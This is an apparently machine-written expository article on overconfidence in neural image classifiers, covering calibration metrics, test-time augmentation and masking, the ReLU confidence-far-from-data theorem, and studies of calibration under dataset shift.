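# Test-time augmentation and overconfident classifiers: does repeated inference on masked inputs make predictions more reliable?

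## Confidence, calibration and inputs unlike the training data

An image classifier is a neural network that takes a picture and returns a probability for each class on a fixed list. The class with the largest probability is its answer, and that probability is its confidence. People use confidence to decide which answers to accept and which to hand to a human, which only works if confidence roughly matches the chance that the answer is right. Often it is much too high, particularly on inputs unlike the training data. This fault is called overconfidence. Two proposed remedies don't change the trained network. Test-time augmentation runs it on several altered copies of one input and combines the predictions. Feedback inference runs it again with its own previous answer as an additional input, to check whether the answer stays the same.

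In an extreme example of overconfidence, *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2014) describes images that are meaningless to people but that neural networks put in a familiar class with 99.99% confidence. These networks did well on standard test sets such as ImageNet, which has more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes, yet one of them classified white noise as a lion. An algorithm searched for these images, so the result proves that such inputs exist but doesn't show how often they occur in practice. Inputs that fit no known class also turn up in ordinary use. In the automated plankton survey described in *End-to-End Segmentation and Classification of Zooplankton Using Shadowgraphy and Convolutional Neural Networks*, the classifier assigned camera aberrations, drifting debris and unidentifiable objects to known classes, with scores ranging from extreme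 confidence to near-random.

One way to check the "lion" label the network gave to static is to cover a small part of the image, run the network again, and repeat with the cover in other positions. If the label stays the same every time, it at least doesn't depend on one patch of pixels. If it keeps changing, the 99.99% confidence was a poor guide. *Uncertainty Quantification Based on Block Masking of Test Images* (2025), from a group at the National Taipei University of Technology, develops this idea into a procedure that slides a patch of random noise across the image and chooses the class that wins most often. The score for that class depends on how high and how steady its probability stays. The idea is appealing, but testing it requires defining the measures of reliability first, because a method can improve one measure and leave another unchanged or make it worse.

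### From raw scores to confidence

The last layer of a classifier produces one raw score per class, a number of any size and either sign. The usual word for these scores is logits. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the total:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

Here $z_k$ is the logit for class $k$ and $K$ is the number of classes. Suppose a network with the classes lion, dog and library gives logits of 4, 2 and 1. The exponentials are 54.6, 7.4 and 2.7, which add up to 64.7, so the probabilities are 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042. The answer is "lion" and the confidence is 84.4%.

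Only the gaps between logits matter in this formula. Logits of −6, −8 and −9 give the same 84.4%, even though every raw score is now low. The probabilities must also add up to 1 over the known classes, so none can be assigned to "none of these", and confidence can never fall below $1/K$. The top probability remains the usual baseline for confidence, but nothing in the formula ties it to accuracy, as *Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust* points out.

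Confidence ignores how the remaining probability spreads over the other classes. Entropy takes it into account:

$$H = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k \ln p_k$$

Entropy is zero when one class has all the probability and highest, at $\ln K$, when all classes are equal. For the lion example it is 0.52, against a maximum of 1.10 for three classes. Outputs of (0.6, 0.4, 0) and (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) have the same confidence, but their entropies are 0.67 and 0.95. Computing entropy doesn't require knowing the right answer, which makes it convenient for inputs unlike the training data but also means it can't show whether a particular answer is correct.

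### Measuring whether confidence deserves trust

A classifier is calibrated when its confidence agrees with its accuracy: of the answers it gives at 70% confidence, 70% are right. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, write the condition as

$$P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ between 0 and 1,}$$

where $\hat{Y}$ is the predicted class, $Y$ the true one and $\hat{P}$ the confidence. No finite test set can check this at every value of $p$. The standard workaround sorts predictions into $M$ groups, or bins, of similar confidence and averages the gaps. This is the expected calibration error, or ECE:

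$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n} \left| \text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m) \right|$$

Here $|B_m|$ is the number of predictions in bin $m$, $n$ is the total number of predictions, and acc and conf are the accuracy and average confidence within the bin.

Suppose a classifier makes five predictions with 90% confidence, four of them right, and five with 60% confidence, two of them right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.1 and 0.2. Each bin holds half the predictions, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.15. Guo and colleagues typically found values between 0.04 and 0.10 for the networks they tested, before any correction.

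A well-known flaw of ECE is that it can be zero even when a classifier's confidence is useless for picking out wrong answers. For example, a classifier that assigned 60% confidence to each of ten answers and got six right would have an ECE of zero. Conde, Barros and colleagues (2023) make the more general objection in *Approaching Test Time Augmentation in the Context of Uncertainty Calibration* that ECE is not a proper scoring rule. A proper scoring rule is a score whose expected value is best when the stated probabilities are the true ones. ECE also depends on where the bin boundaries fall.

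The Brier score is a proper scoring rule. Its simpler version is the average of $(p - o)^2$, where $p$ is the confidence and $o$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A fuller version sums the squared errors over all classes. Lower is better in both versions. The score depends on both calibration and how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, so a change in the score could come from either or both.

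Log loss, also called negative log-likelihood, is the average of $-\ln p_{\text{true}}$, where $p_{\text{true}}$ is the probability given to the correct class. In the earlier example, the loss is 0.17 if the picture is a lion and 3.17 if it is a library. Log loss is also a proper scoring rule, and it is the most sensitive measure here to confident mistakes because it grows without limit as $p_{\text{true}}$ approaches zero. As a result, a few very confident mistakes can dominate the average.

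AUROC is the probability that a score ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, with ties counting as half; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For error detection, the positive cases are right answers and the negative ones are wrong answers. The ten predictions contain 24 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The right answer has the higher confidence in 12 pairs, the two tie in 10, and the wrong answer has the higher confidence in 2, so the AUROC is 17/24, or 0.71. Because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, it does not measure whether the confidence levels are well calibrated.

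The differences are easier to see if the same ten answers keep their classes and only the confidences change:

| Confidence in the two groups | Right answers | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% and 60% (original) | 6 of 10 | 0.15 | 0.225 | 0.71 |
| 80% and 40% | 6 of 10 | 0 | 0.200 | 0.71 |
| 60% for everything | 6 of 10 | 0 | 0.240 | 0.50 |
| 50% and 30% | 6 of 10 | 0.20 | 0.250 | 0.71 |

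All three changes lower the average confidence. Only the cut to 80% and 40% is a clear improvement, and even that doesn't help a user tell right answers from wrong ones.

A real network's confidence can also be far too high and still rank inputs well. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016), Hendrycks and Gimpel gave random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits. Its average confidence on the noise was 91%, but confidence still separated noise from real digits with an AUROC of 0.90, because it was even higher on the real digits.

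### Shifted inputs and novel-class inputs

"Unlike the training data" covers two situations that call for different behaviour. A shifted input belongs to a known class but looks different from the training examples. A novel-class input belongs to none of the known classes. The Taipei group illustrates this with a network trained only on white cats and grey dogs. A grey cat is a shifted input, which the network may call a dog even though the correct answer, "cat", is one of its classes. A white bear is a novel-class input, so any class the network chooses will be wrong. Gawlikowski, Njieutcheu Tassi and colleagues (2021) make the same distinction in *A Survey of Uncertainty in Deep Neural Networks*, between changed conditions, such as plants after rain and after drought, and entirely different data, such as a bird shown to a cat-and-dog network.

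Even small shifts from the training data can cause errors. In *Strike (with) a Pose*, Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018) rendered 30 three-dimensional models of familiar objects, mostly vehicles, in random positions and orientations and passed the images to Inception-v3, a standard ImageNet classifier. For the median object, 3.09% of the answers were right. Rotating an object by about ten degrees could be enough to change a right answer to a wrong one. Errors with a confidence of 0.7 or more occurred across the whole range of poses, but the median confidence was 0.21 for wrong answers and 0.41 for right ones. Confidence was therefore still somewhat useful for ranking answers, even though accuracy was very low. Random poses are a harder test than the photographs people actually take.

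Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, built a test set for each situation out of unmodified photographs. ImageNet-A contains 7,500 pictures of known classes that a pair of ResNet-50 networks misclassified. The team estimates that humans get about 90% of them right, while a different network, DenseNet-121, gets about 2%. ImageNet-O contains 2,000 pictures of things outside ImageNet's 1,000 classes, some of them similar to a known class, such as T. rex, which is close to ImageNet's triceratops. The team kept only pictures that a ResNet-50 had placed in a known class with high confidence. This guarantees bad results for that network, but DenseNet-121, which played no role in the selection, could barely do better than chance at telling these pictures from ordinary ones by its confidence.

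When an input has shifted from the training data, a reliable classifier still gives the right answer or, failing that, lowers its confidence in step with its accuracy. Plain classifiers tend not to do this. Ovadia and colleagues reported in a large 2019 comparison, summarised in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021), that accuracy and calibration both deteriorate under shift.

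A classifier is always wrong on a novel-class input, so the only useful output is a warning, and the warning is useful only if it is rarer on ordinary inputs. On a test set made up entirely of novel-class inputs, accuracy is zero in every bin, so ECE equals the average confidence, and any method that lowers the network's confidence on every input will improve it. An AUROC with known-class inputs as positives and novel-class inputs as negatives avoids this problem, since a uniform drop in confidence leaves it unchanged.

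### Averaging over altered copies

Let $f(x)$ be the logits for an input $x$, and let $t_1, \dots, t_N$ be alterations, such as shifting the picture, mirroring it or covering part of it. The basic form of test-time augmentation is the mean of the softmax outputs:

$$\bar{p}(x) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \text{softmax}\big(f(t_i(x))\big)$$

The class with the largest entry in $\bar{p}$ is the new answer, and the value of that entry is the new confidence. The network's weights stay fixed, unlike in test-time adaptation, which changes the weights or internal statistics in response to new inputs. The method runs the network $N$ times instead of once.

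Suppose a classifier outputs (0.90, 0.05, 0.05), (0.80, 0.10, 0.10) and (0.20, 0.70, 0.10) for three copies of a picture. The mean of these outputs is (0.63, 0.28, 0.08). The confidences for the individual copies are 90%, 80% and 70%, which average 80%, but the confidence of the mean output is 63%. The confidence of the mean can never exceed the mean of the confidences, and it is lower whenever the copies disagree about the top class. Some of the drop in confidence therefore comes from averaging itself, and would occur even if the disagreement had nothing to do with error.

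Test-time augmentation began as a way to win accuracy contests. *Better Aggregation in Test-Time Augmentation* (Shanmugam, Blalock and colleagues, 2020) cites AlexNet as an early case. That network, introduced in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012), averaged its softmax outputs over ten versions of each test picture, made up of five patches of 224 by 224 pixels and their mirror images. *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* (2014) averaged over a picture and its mirror image. *Going Deeper with Convolutions* (2014) averaged over many crops and several networks, after finding that alternatives such as taking the maximum over crops did worse. *94% on CIFAR-10 in 3.29 Seconds on a Single GPU* (2024) reports that the number of crops eventually reached as many as 144 per picture. It uses a weighted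 average of six views and gives the unshifted ones twice the weight of the others.

When Hendrycks and colleagues assembled ImageNet-A, they ran two filter networks on ten crops of every candidate image. They discarded an image if a network classified even one crop correctly, or if either network gave the correct class a probability above 15%. Averaging a ResNet-50's predictions over crops can therefore correct almost no errors on ImageNet-A, so a poor result there would be weak evidence against crop-averaging.

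Researchers later used the copies to judge confidence. In *Confidence from Invariance to Image Transformations*, Bahat and Shakhnarovich (2018) show two pictures with the same softmax confidence, one classified correctly and one not. Across altered versions, the outputs stay fairly stable for the correctly classified picture and fluctuate for the other. They trained a second, small classifier to predict errors from such patterns. *Classification Confidence Estimation with Test-Time Data-Augmentation* (2020) describes the copies as a way to "manufacture" more pictures of the same scene, so that one image can stand in for a test set. Researchers also still use the plain average to judge confidence. *Uncertainty-Guided Dual-Domain Learning for Reliable Skin Lesion Segmentation* (2026) averages the realigned predictions from four flipped or rotated views and computes the entropy of the average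 at each pixel.

### The standards of comparison

To be worthwhile, running a network dozens of times must work better than methods that need less computation or are better established. The method that needs the least is temperature scaling, which divides every logit by one number $T$ before the softmax. With $T = 2$, the lion example's probabilities of 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042 become 0.629, 0.231 and 0.140. The predicted class cannot change. The ranking of inputs by confidence can change only if there are more than two classes. Guo and colleagues choose $T$ by minimising log loss on held-out data, which takes a fraction of a second. For a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes, this cut ECE from 16.5% to 1.3%. They state that the method assumes the held-out and test data come from the same distribution, which is not true when the test inputs are shifted.

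A deep ensemble averages the softmax outputs of several separately trained networks. Monte Carlo dropout runs one network repeatedly, with random internal units switched off each time, and averages the outputs in the same way. Like test-time augmentation, both methods average several predictions, but they vary the network instead of the input. Ovadia and colleagues compared several methods on data that differed from the training data and found that deep ensembles performed best, though an ensemble requires training several networks instead of one.

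*Uncertainty Quantification Based on Block Masking of Test Images* compares masking with plain softmax and Monte Carlo dropout. It leaves out deep ensembles because they need several trained networks, and temperature scaling because it needs a fitting step and did poorly in Ovadia's comparison. Those are fair reasons for someone with a single pretrained network and no labelled data, but the study therefore doesn't show whether masking outperforms deep ensembles, the strongest competitor, or temperature scaling, which needs the least computation.

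### Three claims under one word

When someone reports that repeated inference makes a classifier "more reliable", the word can stand for any of these:

1. More answers are right. Accuracy measures this, and on novel-class inputs it is impossible.
2. Confidence separates right answers from wrong ones better, or known classes from novel ones. AUROC measures this.
3. Confidence is lower. Average confidence and entropy measure this, and if the classifier was overconfident to begin with, a moderate drop will also improve ECE.

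Evidence that a method lowers confidence is easy to mistake for evidence that it better separates unfamiliar inputs from ordinary ones or detects errors. On the scene-recognition dataset Places365, the Taipei group reports that entropy on images of pure noise peaked at 1.43 with masking, against 1.06 for plain softmax. This is evidence of lower confidence, but it would show better separation only if entropy rose by less on ordinary scenes. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence* (2026) tested error detection directly. In one comparison, the mean confidence over altered copies reached an AUROC of 0.865, the same as a single ordinary run, and in another it did modestly better.

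## Why classifiers are confident on unfamiliar inputs, and when they are not

A classifier can be overconfident even on familiar inputs. Guo and colleagues compared LeNet, a five-layer network from 1998, with a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100. LeNet's average confidence closely matched its accuracy. The ResNet was more accurate, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy. This overconfidence is partly due to how classifiers learn.

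### Log loss keeps pushing confidence up

Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce log loss on the training examples. Take a two-class network in which the correct class leads by 2 logits on every training example. Its confidence is 88% and its log loss is 0.127. Doubling the weights and biases in the last layer doubles every lead, which leaves the predicted classes the same but raises confidence to 98% and cuts the loss to 0.018. Doubling them again cuts the loss to 0.0003. The loss never reaches zero, so a network that already classifies every training example correctly can still reduce it by becoming more confident.

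The same step can do harm on new examples. Suppose the network gets 80% of them right, and the class it picks leads by 2 logits whether it is right or wrong. Doubling the last layer raises confidence from 88% to 98% but leaves accuracy at 80%. Average log loss rises from 0.53 to 0.82 because the loss on each mistake rises from 2.1 to 4.0.

Guo and colleagues observed something similar in a 110-layer ResNet. Late in training, its log loss on test images rose while its test error fell from 29% to 27%. Anyone who chooses the final version of a network by accuracy will therefore tend to get an overconfident one.

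Their other experiments are consistent with this explanation. ECE grew as they made a network deeper or wider, and bigger networks fit their training data more easily. Weight decay is a penalty on large weights, so it opposes the doubling in the example. Calibration kept improving as they increased it well past the point where accuracy was best. Batch normalisation, which rescales the signals between layers, made calibration worse in a six-layer network even though accuracy rose slightly. They had no clear explanation for that result, and they do not claim to have established causes for the others.

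All of this concerns inputs like the training data. The training loss doesn't directly constrain the network's outputs on other inputs, because no such inputs contribute to it. Those outputs depend on how the network's formula extends beyond the data, and there is a theorem about this for one very common kind of network.

### Confidence along a ray

*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) studies networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output their input if it is positive ("on") and zero otherwise ("off"). As long as no unit switches between on and off, the network is a linear formula plus a constant. There are finitely many on/off patterns, so the network divides the input space into finitely many flat-sided regions and applies one such formula in each. Convolutions, skip connections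 and the usual kinds of pooling don't change this.

A network small enough to work through by hand has one input number $x$, two hidden units and two classes:

$$f_A(x) = \max(0, x), \qquad f_B(x) = 2\max(0, x - 3)$$

Suppose the training examples of class A lie around $x = 3$ and those of class B around $x = 10$.

| $x$ | Logit for A | Logit for B | Answer | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | 0 | 0 | tie | 50% |
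| 3 | 3 | 0 | A | 95% |
| 6 | 6 | 6 | tie | 50% |
| 10 | 10 | 14 | B | 98% |
| 20 | 20 | 34 | B | 99.9999% |

The network's low confidence at $x = 6$ is appropriate, because that point is halfway between the classes. The point $x = 20$ is far outside the training data, yet the network is more confident there than anywhere inside that range. This is because the network's last bend is at $x = 3$, and beyond it B's lead over A keeps changing by 1 for every unit of $x$.

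For real networks, pick an input $x$ and multiply it by a growing number $\alpha$. The points $\alpha x$ form a ray from the origin. Hein and colleagues prove that for almost every $x$,

$$\lim_{\alpha \to \infty} \; \max_k \frac{e^{f_k(\alpha x)}}{\sum_{j} e^{f_j(\alpha x)}} = 1.$$

The proof has two steps. Each region is convex, meaning that a straight line between two of its points stays inside it, so a ray that leaves a region can never return to it. With finitely many regions, the ray must eventually enter one and stay there. In that last region the logits are $f_k(\alpha x) = \alpha \langle v_k, x \rangle + a_k$, where $v_k$ is the weight vector for class $k$, $\langle v_k, x \rangle$ is its product with the input, and $a_k$ is a constant. Let $k^*$ be the class with the largest slope $\langle v_k, x \rangle$. Its confidence is

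$$\frac{1}{1 + \sum_{k \neq k^*} e^{-\alpha \langle v_{k^*} - v_k,\, x \rangle + a_k - a_{k^*}}}$$

and every exponential in the sum shrinks to zero as $\alpha$ grows.

The theorem requires that no two classes have identical weight vectors in any region. The small network breaks this condition for negative $x$, where both slopes are zero and confidence stays at 50%. Hein and colleagues can hardly imagine a normally trained network breaking it, unless the network's output was constant anyway. The word "almost" excludes directions in which two classes tie exactly for the largest slope.

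Temperature scaling only moves the overconfidence further out. With $T = 2$, the small network's confidence at $x = 10$ drops from 98% to 88%, but at $x = 20$ it is still 99.9%. Any other fixed temperature has the same problem at a large enough $x$. Averaging predictions over altered copies of an input can lower confidence far out on a ray only if the copies get different winning classes.

Not every classifier behaves this way. A radial basis function network computes each logit as a weighted sum of bumps centred on the training examples:

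$$f_k(x) = \sum_{l} w_{kl}\, e^{-\gamma \lVert x - x_l \rVert^2}$$

Far from all the examples every bump is close to zero, so all logits are nearly equal and the softmax gives each of the $K$ classes about $1/K$. Hein and colleagues also work out how far is far enough. Every probability is within $\epsilon$ of $1/K$ once the distance $r$ to the nearest training example satisfies

$$r^2 \geq \frac{1}{\gamma} \ln\!\left( \frac{A}{\ln(1 + K\epsilon)} \right)$$

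where $A$ is the largest total difference in weights between two classes. With two classes, $\gamma = 1$, $A = 10$ and $\epsilon = 0.01$, a distance of 2.5 is enough. So high confidence far from the data is a property of a particular architecture, and softmax alone doesn't produce it. They call it a very important open problem to get a similar guarantee for a class of neural networks.

### Within the range of real pixels

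The theorem requires inputs that can grow without limit, but pixel values have a maximum, so a ray through the space of images soon leaves the set of valid images. Hein and colleagues acknowledge that, for this reason, their result doesn't directly apply to images.

They tested how far one has to go by multiplying images of random noise by a growing factor until the network reached 99.9% confidence. The median factor was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits, 8.1 for CIFAR-10, 9.9 for CIFAR-100 and 28.1 for SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. When they forced the pixel values back into the valid range, at least 98.7% of the images still got a confidence above 95%. These images are valid but very strange, because at a factor of 8, about seven in eight pixel values end up at the maximum.

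Their measurements on ordinary images and unscaled noise are more informative about practice. The table shows the CIFAR-10 network's average confidence on each set and the AUROC for using confidence to distinguish that set from CIFAR-10's own test images. The last two columns are for a network of the same design trained with a remedy for overconfidence.

| Input | Confidence | AUROC | Confidence after remedy | AUROC after remedy |
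|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 test pictures | 94.9% | – | 94.8% | – |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 80.0% | 0.85 | 26.3% | 0.98 |
| CIFAR-100 | 76.4% | 0.86 | 76.4% | 0.85 |
| Classrooms | 73.8% | 0.87 | 74.5% | 0.86 |
| Smoothed noise | 82.5% | 0.83 | 10.0% | 1.00 |
| Noise altered to raise confidence | 100% | 0.04 | 11.2% | 1.00 |

Before the remedy, the network is badly overconfident on ordinary inputs that belong to none of its ten classes. Its confidence on them is between 74% and 83%, where 10% would be cautious. This is still clearly lower than its 94.9% confidence on familiar pictures, so confidence helps to tell familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones. Only the deliberately altered noise fits the ray argument. How strange an input looks to a person is a poor guide to the network's confidence, since the network trained on handwritten digits was 82% confident on handwritten letters, 65%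 on pictures of clothes and 46% on noise.

The remedy is to make noise images half of every training batch and penalise the network's highest class probability on each of them. This penalty alone reduced the CIFAR-10 network's confidence on fresh noise to 10%, but small alterations to the noise could still raise it to 98.5%. A stronger version, adversarial confidence enhancing training (ACET), therefore searches near each noise image for the alteration that raises confidence most, and penalises the network's confidence on the altered image. With ACET, test error on CIFAR-10 was 8.4%, against 8.9% for ordinary training.

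Training on noise lowered the photo classifier's confidence on noise and house numbers, but not on photographs of other things (the CIFAR-100 and classroom rows), which are the unfamiliar inputs it is most likely to receive. The remedy transferred better for the network trained on house numbers, whose confidence on classrooms fell from 72% to 15%. The theorem still holds because the networks still consist of ReLUs. After ACET, noise had to be scaled by a factor of 3 × 10¹⁵ for the digit network to reach 99.9% confidence, but for CIFAR-100 the factor stayed at 9.9.

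### The drift towards a constant guess

Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, report nearly the opposite of what the theorem leads one to expect. As inputs become less like the training data, predictions tend to move towards one fixed output, and that output is close to the best guess the network could make without looking at the input at all. They call it the optimal constant solution:

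$$f^*_{\text{constant}} = \arg\min_{f} \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathcal{L}(f, y_i)$$

Here $y_i$ is the correct answer for training example $i$ and $\mathcal{L}$ is the training loss. For log loss, the best constant prediction assigns each class a probability equal to its share of the training data. With ten equally common classes, each class gets 10%, which is the least confident prediction possible.

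The drift can also make a network more confident. If 95% of the scans in a training set are healthy, the best constant guess is "healthy" with 95% confidence, so by definition a network that drifts towards that guess on an unfamiliar scan becomes more confident of the common answer. The paper's own image classifiers were trained on sets where the constant guess is spread over many classes.

Kang and colleagues tested networks on unfamiliar versions of eight training sets, mostly images. These versions included corrupted CIFAR-10 pictures, drawings and sketches of ImageNet objects, new subtypes of known animals and objects, skin lesions from patients in other countries, blurred faces, and Amazon reviews by new users. They measured each version's unfamiliarity by how well a simple model could be trained to tell it apart from the training data. As unfamiliarity grew, the network's predictions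 moved closer, on average, to the constant guess. This held for convolutional networks and transformers and for three loss functions. The text result is weaker evidence because, to strengthen the shift, the team kept only reviews that the network had misclassified, and wrong answers tend to come with lower confidence anyway.

Their explanation is that the signal from an unfamiliar input weakens at each layer. A layer multiplies the features it receives by a matrix of weights and adds constants called biases. Trained weight matrices respond strongly to only a few directions, and the features of training inputs lie mostly along those directions. The features of an unfamiliar input line up less well with them, so the product is smaller. The next layer weakens the signal further. By the last layers, little of the input is left, and the biases mostly determine the output.

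The team checked these steps in networks trained on handwritten digits and on CIFAR-10. As they rotated the digits or added noise to the CIFAR-10 pictures, the signal in later layers shrank, and a smaller share of it lay along the directions that the weights respond to. When they set the signal at a late layer to zero, so that the biases alone produced the output, the result was close to the best constant guess. A ResNet-50 showed the same trends on sketches and drawings of ImageNet objects.

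Kang and colleagues tested networks that predict a number together with its variance. On unfamiliar inputs, the predicted variance rose towards the constant guess. This rules out the simpler explanation that all outputs shrink towards zero, which would also give equal probabilities in a classifier but would not produce this rise in variance.

They also prove a theorem about a simplified ReLU network with two classes and no biases in the hidden layers. When such a network is deep and wide, training produces weight matrices that respond almost entirely to a single direction. If an input's features have little or no component in that direction in any layer, the final output is small. This doesn't conflict with the ray theorem, which concerns inputs far along a ray, because the proof here only covers inputs of length at most 1.

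The team reports two exceptions to this drift. Adversarial digits, which an algorithm had altered slightly to cause errors, gave predictions further from the constant guess than ordinary digits did, and their features were larger in every layer. A plausible reason is that the algorithm finds the changes that fit the weights. The second exception came from a network that estimates age from a face. Its predictions drifted towards the constant guess when the team blurred the pictures, but away from it when they added impulse noise, which sets random pixels to extreme values. The noise increased both the size of the features and the estimated ages. The team suspects, but isn't sure, that the network responded to the rough texture as if it were wrinkles.

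The effect of this drift depends on what the network was trained to predict. Kang and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with a reward of 1 for a right answer, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. For a network trained to predict these rewards, the constant guess is −3.5 for each class and 0 for abstaining, so abstaining has the highest predicted reward. This network abstained more often as the images got noisier. An ordinary classifier that always picked its most likely class never abstained, though its predictions were drifting too.

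### Why confidence works as a warning at all

The drift helps explain why plain softmax confidence detects unfamiliar inputs fairly well, which is puzzling given the ray theorem. Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021), in *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*, note that researchers often say plain networks cannot tell when an input is unfamiliar, yet report AUROCs between 0.75 and 0.99 for softmax confidence on that task. Methods designed for the task typically raise the AUROC by only 0.01 to 0.05.

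Their analysis starts from the last layer. Leaving biases aside, the logit for class $i$ is the product of a weight vector $w_i$ and the final features $z$, which can be written with lengths and an angle:

$$z_i^{\text{logit}} = \lVert w_i \rVert \, \lVert z \rVert \cos\theta_i$$

The length of the feature vector acts like an inverse temperature. If it halves, every logit halves, as in temperature scaling with $T = 2$. The angle measures how well the combination of features matches the class. An unfamiliar picture contains fewer of the patterns that the network's filters respond to, so its feature vector tends to be shorter. The patterns it does contain rarely occur in the usual combinations, so its features also match the classes less well.

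A poor match lowers confidence reliably only if the classes' weight vectors point in evenly spaced directions. Pearce and colleagues prove that, under simplifying assumptions, this arrangement minimizes log loss, and they found roughly the same arrangement in trained networks. They also froze the last layer in various arrangements and trained the rest of the network on three kinds of handwritten digit. Accuracy was about 99.5% with every arrangement, but confidence separated digits from pictures of clothes well only when the arrangement was even or the last layer was left free to learn.

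In another test they trained a network on digits shrunk to 9 by 9 pixels, each black or white, and fed it about 100 million random patterns. The patterns it classified most confidently looked like noisy digits. High confidence therefore went with resemblance to digits, rather than being scattered arbitrarily over the space of inputs as the ray theorem might lead one to fear.

Pearce and colleagues reply to Hein and colleagues that multiplying an input by a large number is an odd way to make it unfamiliar. It's the obvious way when the input is only one or two numbers, and diagrams in papers on the subject tend to show that case. Multiplying a photograph mostly changes its brightness, and it's unclear whether a very bright digit should count as unfamiliar. The objection seems right for ordinary use, but it doesn't help against someone who searches for inputs that produce high confidence, and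 Pearce and colleagues explicitly exclude adversarial inputs.

Confidence still fails fairly often to separate familiar from unfamiliar inputs. To find out why, researchers trained a ResNet-18 on each of five small-image datasets and tested it on the other four. Entropy separated familiar from unfamiliar pictures with an average AUROC of 0.884. A second score, which fits clusters to the features of the training pictures and flags pictures whose features fall outside them, reached 0.926. They attribute the difference of 0.042 to softmax itself, because some unfamiliar features lie outside the clusters but in regions where softmax is confident. They attribute the remaining 0.074, the gap to a perfect AUROC of 1, to overlap, where an unfamiliar picture and a training picture produce nearly the same final features. This split is an estimate because it assumes that the clusters describe the training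 features well.

If this account is roughly right, feature overlap is a bigger problem than the runaway confidence the theorem describes. Adjusting the outputs cannot solve it, because two inputs with the same final features get the same outputs. Running the network again on an altered input at least produces new features.

Networks pretrained on ImageNet did far better, with an average AUROC of 0.995 for entropy. But Pearce and colleagues tested them on different datasets (satellite images, cancer tissue, pets, flowers and bean leaves). These datasets look so different from each other that the task is easier, which probably explains some of the improvement.

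### Confidence falls, but accuracy falls further

The findings are consistent because they concern different kinds of unfamiliar input. Multiplying an input by a large number makes its features grow, and confidence approaches 1. Images from a different source than the training data usually produce smaller features and lower confidence, but an adversary can make those features grow again while keeping the pixel values valid. Test-time augmentation and feedback inference are mostly meant for images from a different source, where the network's lower confidence already provides some warning.

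The warning is often much too weak. The CIFAR-10 network, for example, was 74% to 83% confident on novel-class inputs. Overconfidence is harder to see on shifted inputs, because some answers are still right. Li and Hoiem measured it in *Improving Confidence Estimates for Unfamiliar Examples* by leaving part of each class out of training. They trained one ResNet-18 to recognise gender from faces aged 18 to 59, then tested it on younger and older ones. They tested others on new breeds of cat and dog, or new species of mammal, bird, fish, and reptile or amphibian.

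| Task | Errors, familiar | Errors, shifted | ECE, familiar | ECE, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender, new ages | 2.8% | 14.7% | 0.013 | 0.109 |
| Cat or dog, new breeds | 1.6% | 9.5% | 0.010 | 0.078 |
| Kind of animal, new species | 10.4% | 29.1% | 0.048 | 0.187 |

We can roughly estimate the network's average confidence by adding its ECE to its accuracy, assuming it was overconfident at every confidence level. For gender, that gives about 98.5% on familiar ages and 96.2% on new ones, so confidence fell by about 2 points while accuracy fell by 12. For the animals, confidence fell by about 5 points while accuracy fell by 19.

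Even when the gender network was at least 99% confident, it was 12 times as likely to be wrong on the new ages as on the familiar ones. Temperature scaling fitted on familiar faces removed 73% of the ECE on those faces but only 20% on the new ages. The amount of overconfidence appears to depend a lot on the shift. On a fourth task, Li and Hoiem compared two collections of photographs that different teams had gathered from the same website, and ECE rose only from 0.005 to 0.010.

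Confidence on unfamiliar inputs also depends on the network, and the older results need updating. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) compared three newer ImageNet classifiers, ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA, with three older ones. On familiar pictures, the newer networks were underconfident. ConvNeXt was right 86.2% of the time with an ECE of 0.094, while an older vision transformer was right 81.8% of the time with an ECE of 0.038. On ImageNet-V2, a new set of pictures collected in the same way as the original, ECE rose by 0.016 to 0.051 for the older networks and fell by 0.022 to 0.037 for the newer ones. The newer networks' ECE also fell as pictures were corrupted more heavily.

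Part of this apparent good behaviour under shift comes from two errors cancelling out. For example, a network might have 86% accuracy and 77% confidence before a shift, and 70% accuracy and 69% confidence after it. The gap shrinks from 9 points to 1, but confidence has fallen by only half as much as accuracy. Hekler and colleagues give the same explanation: shift raised confidence relative to accuracy in all the networks they tested, and the newer ones were underconfident to begin with. The rise was smaller in the newer networks, which is a real improvement. Their results on ImageNet-A also favour the newer networks, but that test puts one of the older ones, a ResNet-50, at a disadvantage because ImageNet-A consists of pictures that ResNet-50s got wrong.

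The improvement may not carry over to other tasks. Hekler and colleagues retrained four of the designs, including ConvNeXt and BEiT, on pictures of skin lesions and then corrupted the test pictures. In all four, calibration got worse as errors increased. They suspect that the good results on ImageNet come from pretraining on huge numbers of similar pictures, but they did not test the possible causes separately. *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025) describes calibration under shift as still largely under-studied.

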